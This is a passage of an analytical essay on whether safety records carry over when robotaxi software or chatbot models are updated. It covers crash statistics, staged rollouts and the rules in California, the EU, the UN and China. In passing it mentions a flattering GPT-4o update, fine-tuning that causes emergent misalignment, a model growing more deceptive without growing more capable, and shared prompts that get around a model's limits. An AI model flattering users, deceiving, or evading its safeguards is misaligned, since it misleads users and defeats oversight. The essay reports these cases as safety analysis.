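Popov divides driving into five kinds of conditions, each with its own accident rate and its own share of the miles. At first, the assessor expects the most dangerous conditions to make up 10% of driving. Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident, with about a quarter of those miles in the most dangerous conditions. The estimated accident rate in those conditions falls, but the assessor now expects them to make up 23% of driving. Popov's inputs imply that the overall estimate therefore rises from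 about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. In a model with a single accident rate, the same 500 miles would have lowered the estimate.

Popov contrived the example, and its accident rates are far above those of real robotaxis. But the problem is realistic, especially if an update lets cars enter freeways or drive in heavier rain. An assessor could apply the two-version formula to each kind of driving separately, but each kind would have only part of the old record and would need its own φ.

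The formulas also assume that failures are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines what happens when an assessor is not certain that this holds from one decision of a car's safety monitor to the next. Confidence first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls toward zero. Even an unreliable monitor may make no errors during a long stretch of calm conditions. Greater doubt about independence lowers the guaranteed confidence.

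### Could the method work for chatbots?

These papers mostly use vehicles and nuclear plants as examples. The formulas require only a count of occasions and failures, so a chatbot's replies could be counted instead of miles. But three of the difficulties would be worse for a chatbot.

Chatbots fail too often for a formula that requires a record without failures to be widely useful. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 include 25 replies per 100,000 that helped with violent wrongdoing, so the formula could apply only to harms so grave that nobody has yet detected one. It is also doubtful that failures are independent, because once users share a prompt that gets around a model's limits, thousands of harmful replies can follow within days.

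A high φ would also be hard to defend for a new model. In the comparison of nine model families on rule-breaking, five did not get worse, which would suggest a φ of about 0.56. With a φ that low in the car example, B would need about 280 million miles of its own after A's 69 million, slightly more than RAND's figure for a car with no history.

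## How soon can a new version earn a record of its own, and can outsiders see it?

If an assessor can't justify a high φ, most of the evidence for a new version has to come from its own use. How long that takes depends on the size of the fleet or user base and on how rare the feared event is. Waymo reported 170.7 million rider-only miles through December 2025, 220.6 million through March 2026, and 271.3 million through June. The fleet drove 100.6 million miles in those 181 days, or about 3.9 million a week, at almost the same pace in both quarters.

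### Is it safer than human drivers?

Readers can calculate how many crashes Waymo's cars have had from two figures the company publishes, the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided. For example, Waymo reports that its cars had 94.8% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars.

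Waymo has no separate comparison for deaths, but a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, provides numbers for a rough benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, twice RAND's national figure, partly because a fatal crash between two cars adds two drivers to the count.

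By the 3/n rule, a version beats the human benchmark at 95% confidence once it has driven a crash-free distance equal to three divided by the human crash rate. The table shows that distance and how long Waymo's whole fleet would take to drive it.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Miles needed without a crash | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
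| Any injury | 0.67 (183 crashes) | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 (80 crashes) | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.4 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (3 crashes) | 0.21 | 14 million | 25 days |
| Death | | 0.022 | 136 million | 8 months |

With RAND's figure of 275 million miles, the last row would be 16 months. One fatal crash, even if another driver caused it, would raise the miles needed from 136 million to 215 million, which would take more than a year.

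These times assume that every car switches to the new version on the same day, that the mix of roads and weather stays the same, and that no crash occurs. Waymo releases software in phases, so the real times are longer. The assumption of no crashes often fails for common crash types. If a new version crashed as often as the fleet has so far, it would have a 42% chance of at least one airbag crash in its first 1.9 million miles. But after two weeks with the whole fleet, a version could have six airbag crashes and still beat the human benchmark, and a version that crashed at the fleet's rate would have a 99% chance of having no more than six.

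However, a version that crashed twice as often as its predecessors would also pass that test about 82% of the time. Waymo's cars are so far below the human rate for these crashes that an update could make them much worse and still leave them far below it.

### Is it no worse than the last version?

Suppose an analyst knows the old version's crash rate exactly and waits until the new version has driven far enough that nine crashes would be expected at that rate. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 18. The analyst could raise an alarm at 15 or more crashes. Assuming crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a version with an unchanged rate would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time, and a version with a doubled rate would set off the alarm 79% of the time. With fewer than about nine expected crashes, no threshold gives both a false alarm rate this low and a detection rate this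 high.

At the old rate, it takes 13 million miles, or 24 days, to expect nine crashes with any injury. It takes 31 million miles, or eight weeks, for airbag crashes, and 814 million miles, or four years, for crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure is very uncertain because the old rate for those crashes is based on only three. The 95% range for that rate would put the requirement between about 280 million and 3.9 billion miles.

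If Waymo released software every two weeks, roughly as often as Tesla has released sub-versions, no version could drive more than about 8 million miles before the next one arrived. That is enough to show that a version has a lower rate of airbag crashes than human drivers, but only about a quarter of the miles needed to detect a doubling of the crash rate.

The calculation treats the old rate as known, which is reasonable only if the analyst pools many earlier versions. Comparing a version with only its immediate predecessor takes more driving, because each would have to drive enough for about 18 expected crashes, or some 61 million miles for airbag crashes. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A 20% rise needs about 165 expected crashes, which for airbag crashes means 560 million miles and almost three years.

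Most crashes also have little to do with the robotaxi's software. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's driverless car was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. If an update doubled only that kind of crash, the total would rise by about 16%. An analyst who counted every injury crash would need around 395 million miles, or nearly two years, to notice the increase. Counting only crashes of that kind would cut this to about 45 million miles, or less than three months. But someone would have to judge the car's role in each crash, and Waymo doesn't share information about fault.

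### Staged rollout as a calculation

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to a small part of the fleet and widens the release as evidence arrives. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast the developer may widen it. They calculate how much further the system can operate before the risk of a mishap (whatever event the assessor most wants to avoid) passes a chosen limit, rather than estimating a crash rate.

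The assessor starts with P, the probability that the version has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, it causes mishaps at some unknown rate q per mile. After m miles without a mishap, the confidence that the next f miles will also pass without one is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ⁺ᶠ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ]

Since nobody knows q, the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. If q were very high, a mishap would probably have happened already, and if it were very low, one would be unlikely in the next f miles, so the worst value lies in between. At that value, the result depends only on P and the ratio of future miles to past miles. With P = 0.92, the assessor can have 95% confidence of no mishap over a future distance five times that already driven. With P = 0.82, that future distance is only equal to the distance already driven, and with P = 0.5 it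 is a fifth of it.

Suppose Waymo defines a mishap as a serious injury that its software causes, sets P at 0.92, and installs a new version on 1% of its cars. Those cars drive 39,000 miles in a week. If they have no mishaps, that record justifies another 195,000 miles, enough for 5% of the fleet to use the version in the second week. If that week also passes without a mishap, the combined record justifies 1.17 million miles, enough for 30% of the fleet in the third week. After a third week without a mishap, the whole fleet could use the version for 12 days. If Waymo went straight from 1% to the whole fleet, the first allowance of 195,000 miles would last about eight hours.

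Bishop and colleagues give a similar example with new vehicles. Five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap. That record would justify another ten years of operation at the same fleet size. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the record justifies only ten months at the same level of confidence. If it starts by adding three a month for the first year, the justified period stays at or above about 15 months.

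Most of the confidence in these examples comes from P. If the version has a 92% chance of being free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 92% chance of never causing a mishap, however far it drives. The clean record raises that figure by only three percentage points for the next stretch of driving. Bishop and colleagues think a P this high is plausible for something like a mining truck or a metro train with a simple safety monitor, but not for a car sold to the public for use on any road.

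For such cars, they suggest the weaker belief that the accident rate is *probably* below some very low limit. With their example limit of one accident per 100 million kilometres, the calculation stays accurate for about a million kilometres. After that, the accidents that the limit allows are no longer negligible. A small test fleet might take years to drive that far, but Waymo's whole fleet does so in little more than a day.

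A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up. The method also assumes the vehicle doesn't change, so it covers only the time between updates. Bishop and colleagues say an assessor could keep the earlier miles after showing convincingly that an update did no harm, but they leave combining their method with the calculations that use φ to future work.

A small first stage also reveals only very large regressions. At their usual rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 0.03 injury crashes in 39,000 miles. A version 100 times as dangerous would probably cause at least one, but a version ten times as dangerous would have about a 77% chance of causing none. For vehicles, then, the main benefit of a 1% stage is to limit the harm, as Waymo's mileage caps do.

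Miles can also be the wrong measure of exposure. Sataua reports that Waymo gradually brought back freeway rides from late July 2026, after the construction-zone incidents in May. The closure incident that contributed to November's ban came more than three months after rides resumed. For this fault, the relevant exposure was the number of freeway closures the cars had encountered, which could be small even after millions of freeway miles.

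### One per cent of a chatbot's users

If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sends ten messages a week, ChatGPT writes 12 billion replies a week. A new version released to 1% of users would write 120 million replies in its first week, or about 714,000 an hour. The table shows how soon it would have written enough replies for the same test as before, which is the number expected to include nine bad replies at the old rate. The first row uses the rate at which GPT-5.2 helped with violent wrongdoing.

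| Old rate of bad replies | Replies needed to detect a doubling | With 1% of users | With all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per 100,000 | 36,000 | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1 per million | 9 million | 13 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 per 10 million | 90 million | 5 days | 1.3 hours |
| 1 per billion | 9 billion | 75 weeks | 5 days |

For common failures, a developer could have an answer within hours, and the slowest step would be grading the replies. The developer should probably still wait a week, because people ask different things at night and at weekends. One determined user can also produce dozens of bad replies, and this clustering makes the true requirements somewhat higher.

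The table assumes that graders make no mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares its monitoring to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad, and the grader flags it along with ten good ones. If the bad replies double, the flagged total rises from 11 to 12 per 10,000. The developer then needs about 700,000 replies, rather than 90,000, to detect the change, but that is still only an hour's traffic. The greater difficulty is that a new version may write in a different style. If that raised the false flags from ten to eleven, the total would also be 12, the same as if the bad replies had doubled.

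More traffic doesn't reveal harm any sooner if the harm takes time to develop. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was over a million people when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). If the share is the same today, a 1% rollout would include about 18,000 such people in its first week. The developer could grade the replies they received immediately, but it wouldn't know how they were doing two months later, and by then it may have replaced the version.

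Even a complete medical history might not show which version was responsible. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that can switch to a different model when a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional subject. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system routes each message separately (quoted in Willison, 2025). A single distressing conversation could therefore contain replies from two or three models.

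### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published results from real use 24 days later. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve replies to people in distress. The table compares the new version with the previous GPT-5 model. A reply counts as failing if it doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines.

| Subject | Fall in failing replies in real use | Failing replies on difficult tests | Fall on difficult tests |
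|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% |

Developers rarely publish deployment evidence for one version within weeks, as OpenAI did here. All the figures indicate an improvement, but the gains on the tests are probably inflated in two of the three rows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the tests were built around cases that existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to do poorly on them. The figures from real use don't have that problem, and they show smaller improvements for those two subjects.

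But the figures from real use have other weaknesses. OpenAI gives the percentage falls without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether failing replies fell from 30% to about 10% of these conversations or from 3% to 1%. It also made other changes during this period, including sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards, so that figure isn't a record of the new version alone. An A/B test over the same weeks would have separated the model's effect from that of the safeguards.

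Outside psychiatrists and psychologists also found an improvement, but a smaller one. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures have a different baseline. Any two reviewers agreed about a reply 71% to 77% of the time. None of these figures measures whether users came to less harm.

Both versions were called GPT-5, but the addendum labels their results separately, as "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3", so readers can see what got worse. The share of safe replies on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and wrong answers on a test of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Both changes are small, but the headline figures leave them out. Not all the improvements lasted, since replies that encouraged emotional reliance became more common again with GPT-5.4.

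### Which version was driving?

Waymo pools data across its software releases. It argues that the newest miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so much, and that it may be able to study shorter periods as mileage accumulates. Readers can already do this roughly by comparing successive totals. At 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers, which implies about three crashes if the human benchmark was the same as now. The cumulative count in June was also three, so Waymo's cars may have had no such crash in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had about 21 over the same distance.

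That would be strong evidence about recent software, but the count may still rise because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after it obtains the police report. The same subtraction gives about 0.33 airbag crashes per million miles for those six months, compared with 0.27 before, a difference that could easily be chance. Both results average over all the releases in use during the half-year, and Waymo's data don't identify those releases.

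Federal crash reports may not fill this gap. NHTSA's reporting form asks which version of the automated system was in use, but a company can claim that the answer is confidential, and the agency then removes it from the public file. Teoh and colleagues didn't count how often companies do this, but they found that nearly all the written crash descriptions contained redactions and that companies had withheld some completely.

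To calculate a version's crash rate, outsiders would need the miles it drove as well as a complete list of versions. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage. Cruise's cars, for example, had 41 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate from them. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and by whether a human was supervising. They don't ask for mileage by software version, which would be the most useful addition for judging updates.

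The study is good independent evidence about Waymo's past safety. The three researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, removed those that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged which of the remaining 736 an ordinary driver would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the method differs from Waymo's own and leads to the same broad conclusion.

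The study is weaker evidence about current software. Teoh and colleagues describe the 68% reduction as applying to Waymo's current technology, but their data end in December 2024, 19 months before the study appeared. Waymo had driven 50 million driverless miles by the end of that month and has driven more than four times that many since. The study's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Better software could explain the drop, but so could chance, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023. The researchers also note that two earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, and take this as a sign that Waymo stays safe as its technology develops. Because those studies used different methods, comparing the results can't rule out changes in safety between releases.

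IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. NHTSA also made monitoring harder in June 2025 by raising the amount of damage that makes a minor crash reportable. Releases after that month would have fewer reported crashes than earlier ones even if the cars drove exactly as before.

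### What Tesla's volunteers can see

Tesla owners know which software version they are using, and some use a shared tracker to record every time they have to take over. The tracker has the version labels that Waymo's data lack, but it covers much less driving. When v14.1 arrived, the tracker showed about 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, the most serious kind of takeover. After v14.2 reached many more owners, the figure fell almost to its level under v13, and the software seemed to have become much worse.

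Roth examined the records of 387 volunteers and concluded that it hadn't. The early figure came from a handful of drivers. If it rested on a single disengagement, the 95% range would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles, which includes the later, settled figure of about 1,950 miles. The settled figure is still about five times the distance for v13.2.9. Inexperienced drivers who joined during a free trial weren't the explanation either, since leaving out everyone with fewer than 50 miles barely changed the results.

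Roth found one real regression, in v14.3.2. More drives included some kind of disengagement, and owners complained of navigation failures and braking for no reason. Critical disengagements did not increase, and performance began to recover in v14.3.3. Roth blames Tesla's rewritten compiler, but the compiler arrived with v14.3, so it doesn't explain why the problems were confined to v14.3.2.

The volunteers selected themselves, and cautious drivers take over sooner than relaxed ones. Roth tried to allow for this by comparing the same people on v13 and v14, and found a slight improvement, but only 17 had usable data for both. Three quarters of the v14 records contained no critical disengagement, so the comparison left out many of the people for whom the software worked best. The tracker is also far too small to detect changes in the crash rate. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million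 miles with a human supervising, so volunteers would have to drive nearly 48 million miles on a single version to detect a doubling of that rate.

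## What must a developer show again after an update?

Outsiders can rarely tell which version produced a record, but regulators can require evidence before or after a developer releases an update. Their requirements also determine how much of the old record counts. They differ on which changes create a new duty, what evidence the developer must renew, and whether it may reuse the old record.

Two hypothetical updates make the rules easier to compare. In the first, a robotaxi company retrains its driving planner but keeps the same vehicles, streets, speeds and hours. In the second, a developer trains its chatbot's model further to sound warmer, without adding any new ability.

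### California: approval for new conditions, not new software

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some applied at once and others follow in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The legal text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, lists seven changes that a company with a deployment permit may not make until the DMV approves them:

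- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- driving in conditions that the permit had ruled out
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

Software releases are not on the list, so the retrained planner needs no new permit, even if every weight has changed. A company would, however, need approval to start its service an hour earlier. The DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys functions that it left out of its application, but this power doesn't cover a change in how well the car performs existing functions.

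A company applying for its first permit must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. To amend a permit, it needs 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case supported by data from road tests or simulation. For heavy trucks, each distance is ten times as long.

These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. Waymo's whole fleet covers 25,000 miles in little more than an hour. A car that had injury crashes ten times as often as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would still have about a 39% chance of driving 25,000 miles without one, and a 15% chance of driving 50,000. Test mileage can show that a system copes with ordinary driving in a new area, but most of the evidence about crashes has to come from the safety case.

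The mileage rule doesn't require all the miles to be driven on one software version, so a company that updates its cars during testing can apparently combine miles from different versions. First-time applicants must also submit a year of crash reports and data on hard-braking events. If a company released an update every two weeks, that year would cover 26 versions.

California's rules for trucks let a company drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in one test phase outside the state, if it reports on them as fully as California requires. The rules don't specify how many miles, if any, driven with older software can count.

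California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that manufacturers must refine a safety case throughout the system's life. The department accepts a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and extensive. But the adopted section on deployment requires an updated description only when a company applies to change its permit. The department's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft that shows old and new wording together, would have required companies to report any material change to the safety case within 10 business days. The adopted section omits this requirement. Under it, the DMV might have learned about the retrained planner soon after release, if the company judged the change to be material.

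The rules put more pressure on companies to update than to hold back. A manufacturer must certify that it will update its system when needed to improve safety, and by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. If it sells or leases cars to the public, it must not let them drive themselves until they have the latest validated updates. An owner who preferred a version with a long record couldn't legally keep using it.

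California requires specific new evidence after a failure. The DMV can restrict a service immediately when it finds an "imminent hazard". It gave this reason in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. To have such a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. Millions of earlier miles without a crash would help little, because the DMV needs to know whether Waymo's new software recognises a closed construction zone. The rules don't specify how many closures the software must handle correctly before the restriction is lifted.

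According to Inside Global Tech, robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules do not change. Waymo therefore went to both agencies about its new Ojai vehicle.

### The UN and the EU: does the update affect the approval?

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Under type approval, an update can change an approved vehicle so that it no longer matches its approval.

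UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires a carmaker to run a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years at a time. For each update, the carmaker has to record what changed, check whether the change affects any approved system and assess its effect on safety. If the update affects an approved system, the carmaker must go back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update itself. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

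The EU's main type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, divides amendments into revisions and extensions. An amendment is a revision if the vehicle still meets the requirements and no inspection or test needs to be repeated. It is an extension if further tests are necessary. The authority decides which it is, but only after the manufacturer has recognised that the update changes something in the approved file. Earlier test results remain valid for the parts that the update doesn't affect.

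This works well for brakes or headlights, which a laboratory can test separately, but retraining a planner may affect every part of the driving.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set is a type-approval regulation that covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and is unlikely to take effect before early 2027. The other is a parallel technical regulation, whose requirements include simulation, track tests, road tests, a safety case and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from service, according to a session report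 on GlobalAutoRegs.

This approach resembles Waymo's argument that a sound approval process connects one release to the next. An authority that has audited the process can accept many updates without repeating every test, but a weakness in the process could affect every update the authority accepts this way. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology, which seems right.

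### China: no update without filing

In a joint notice in February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened control of over-the-air updates, which carmakers send to cars wirelessly. A carmaker must file an update with the ministry before releasing it. If the update changes technical parameters that the ministry has approved, or concerns automated driving functions, the carmaker needs approval first. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, so the carmaker must also file it with the market regulator. In April 2025, the ministry told carmakers to test such software thoroughly and not to use customers as testers.

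That last instruction may protect drivers from unfinished software, but it could also discourage staged rollouts. A small first release is sometimes the only way to find out how real traffic reacts to a new version. Without one, a carmaker has to rely more on simulation and on the old version's record.

The table shows what the three sets of rules would probably require for the retrained planner, assuming the car already has the necessary permit or approval.

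| Rules | Application before release? | Evidence to renew | Use of the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Whatever the company's own safety case needs | No limit based on software version |
| UN and EU | Yes, if the planner affects an approved system | Tests that the authority thinks the change affects | Results for unaffected parts stay valid |
| China | Yes | Tests of the changed driving function | No fixed share |

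### When does an AI model become a new one?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess the system again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, its provider can avoid reassessment by describing the changes in advance and having the first assessment cover them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

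Neither invented update would normally fall under that rule. Vehicles have their own approval law, and a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because some people ask it for medical advice. The models behind chatbots come under separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

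The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a model counts as new. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads this to mean that the original developer's later work never creates a new model. A developer could thoroughly retrain how a model behaves and sell it under a new name, and it would still legally be the same model.

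Under a different rule, other companies that modify the model become providers of a new one if their changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, they need only document the modification. The Commission expects most changes to fall below the threshold, which limits the burden on small companies. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. The further training that caused emergent misalignment, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

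The guidelines are not binding, and the threshold is less precise than it looks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that a company may not know how much computing power the original model took to train, and that the guidelines leave "significant change" largely to case-by-case judgement.

Classifying an updated model as the same model doesn't entitle its developer to rely on the first safety assessment indefinitely. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess risks continuously throughout the life of any model with systemic risk, and it presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The classification determines which legal file an update belongs in, but not how much of the evidence in that file is still valid.

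### Updating a safety report

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part in which developers promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe the versions on offer and how they differ.

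After release, the developer runs light tests at points it chooses, such as after a given period or amount of further training. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, access to new tools, and changes in how people use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before the changed model goes on the market, but it needn't repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

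A serious incident or near miss can also trigger an update to a developer's report, even if it involved a similar model instead of the developer's own. Evidence from one model may therefore count against a similar model with a clean record. For example, if another company's model attacked outsiders during a test, a developer with a similar model might have to reconsider its report.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They don't have to if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

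The update that makes the chatbot sound warmer would meet these rules fairly easily. The developer can release it without changing the report unless it judges that the chatbot's tendencies have changed materially, in which case it must first do a full assessment. But the developer may lack the test it needs to make that judgement. OpenAI lacked such a test before its flattering GPT-4o update.

Flattery also does not fit clearly under the risks that the code requires every developer to assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But the code mentions public mental health among the harms that developers should consider when they look for further risks, so a careful developer could include flattery.

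### What counts as "similarly safe"?

The code's clearest provision on carrying over evidence lets a developer do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer applies this provision separately to each kind of systemic risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published, or have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

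The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on light tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Small increases that don't materially raise the risk are allowed.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

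The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the developer can skip independent external testing for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It may not need to publish summaries of its reports either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

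Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 took much the same form. The experience with Mythos 5 shows what can go wrong when the earlier model is assessed too favourably. The code covers such cases by giving the developer six months, after a reference model loses its status, to find another or do the work it skipped. Many users may have moved on to newer models by then.

The second condition works well for dangers that grow with ability, such as help with designing a biological weapon. A model that knows less chemistry and biology than its predecessor will probably give less effective help. The condition works less well for bad habits, because a model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable. The developer has to rely on the third condition for those, and it covers only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. The warmer chatbot would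 easily meet the second condition, since its abilities haven't changed, even if it had begun to flatter its users.

Small updates could also add up to a material change. Version C may differ materially from A even if B is only slightly more capable than A, and C only slightly more capable than B. The code limits such chains, because B can serve as a reference only after a full assessment of its own. It is less clear whether an assessment that left out the exempted parts would count as full.

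In *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research group FAR.AI, Siméon Campos calls the provision "pretty broad ranging" and says it is one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the most advanced models. That focus is sensible if evaluators are scarce, but it means a model slightly behind the frontier may never face independent testing, even if a billion people use it.

### California and New York: publish when the change is substantial

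California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can put all this in a system card, and they don't need the state's permission to release the model.

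The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough for a new report. Outsiders can then hold the company to its own definition and compare that definition with other companies'. But a company that chooses a narrow definition will have to write fewer reports. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Sol in an addendum to an earlier card, which shows that a report on a modified model can rely heavily on the previous one.

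New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, including the requirement to report on new and substantially modified models. A change in a model's tone would probably not require a report in either state, because the risk assessments cover catastrophes such as mass deaths, not harms such as a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication.

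### Who should decide that a change is minor?

Under nearly all these rules, the developer first judges whether an update matters. The main objection is that the developer benefits from calling an update minor, because that means less work and an earlier release. It may also misjudge an update in good faith, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with updates that they later reversed. If regulators examine only the changes that developers consider important, they will miss the ones whose importance nobody recognised.

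Developers object that review takes time and that reports can become a routine exercise. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the EU code in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that reporting on compliance every six months would divert safety researchers to writing redundant documents. It called for updates only after major shifts in a model's risk. The final code keeps a six-month rule for reports on the most capable models but allows the three exceptions.

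The harm from delaying an update can be estimated for robotaxis. California's DMV may take up to 30 business days to check that an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, or 12 weeks in total. Waymo's fleet has about 2.6 injury crashes a week. If an update would prevent a fifth of them, a 12-week delay would lead to about six more injury crashes. If it would prevent only 1%, the same delay would lead to about 0.3 more.

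Review can also prevent crashes. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and the company took 24 days to notice, the update would cause about nine extra crashes. Delaying the first update, which prevents a fifth of crashes, would be worthwhile only if there were at least about a 70% chance that review would stop a release as bad as this one. For the update that prevents 1%, the chance would need to be only about 3.5%. The case for review is stronger if the feared failure is a death or is hard to notice, and weaker if the company uses a staged rollout.

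These figures cover only injury crashes, and they depend on reviewers being able to recognise a bad update. Reviewers who saw only the developer's own test results would probably have approved the GPT-4o update too. Still, the calculation supports treating urgent safety fixes differently from updates that mainly make a ride smoother or a chatbot more pleasant. The EU code allows some flexibility of this kind. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

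A regulator could also check how developers classify their updates without having to approve each one. It could require developers to log every release, with their reasons for calling it minor, and examine a random sample. UN Regulation No. 156 already requires carmakers to keep much of this information. For chatbots, the log would have to cover system prompts, filters and routers as well as weights, since some of the worst failures after updates began outside the model.
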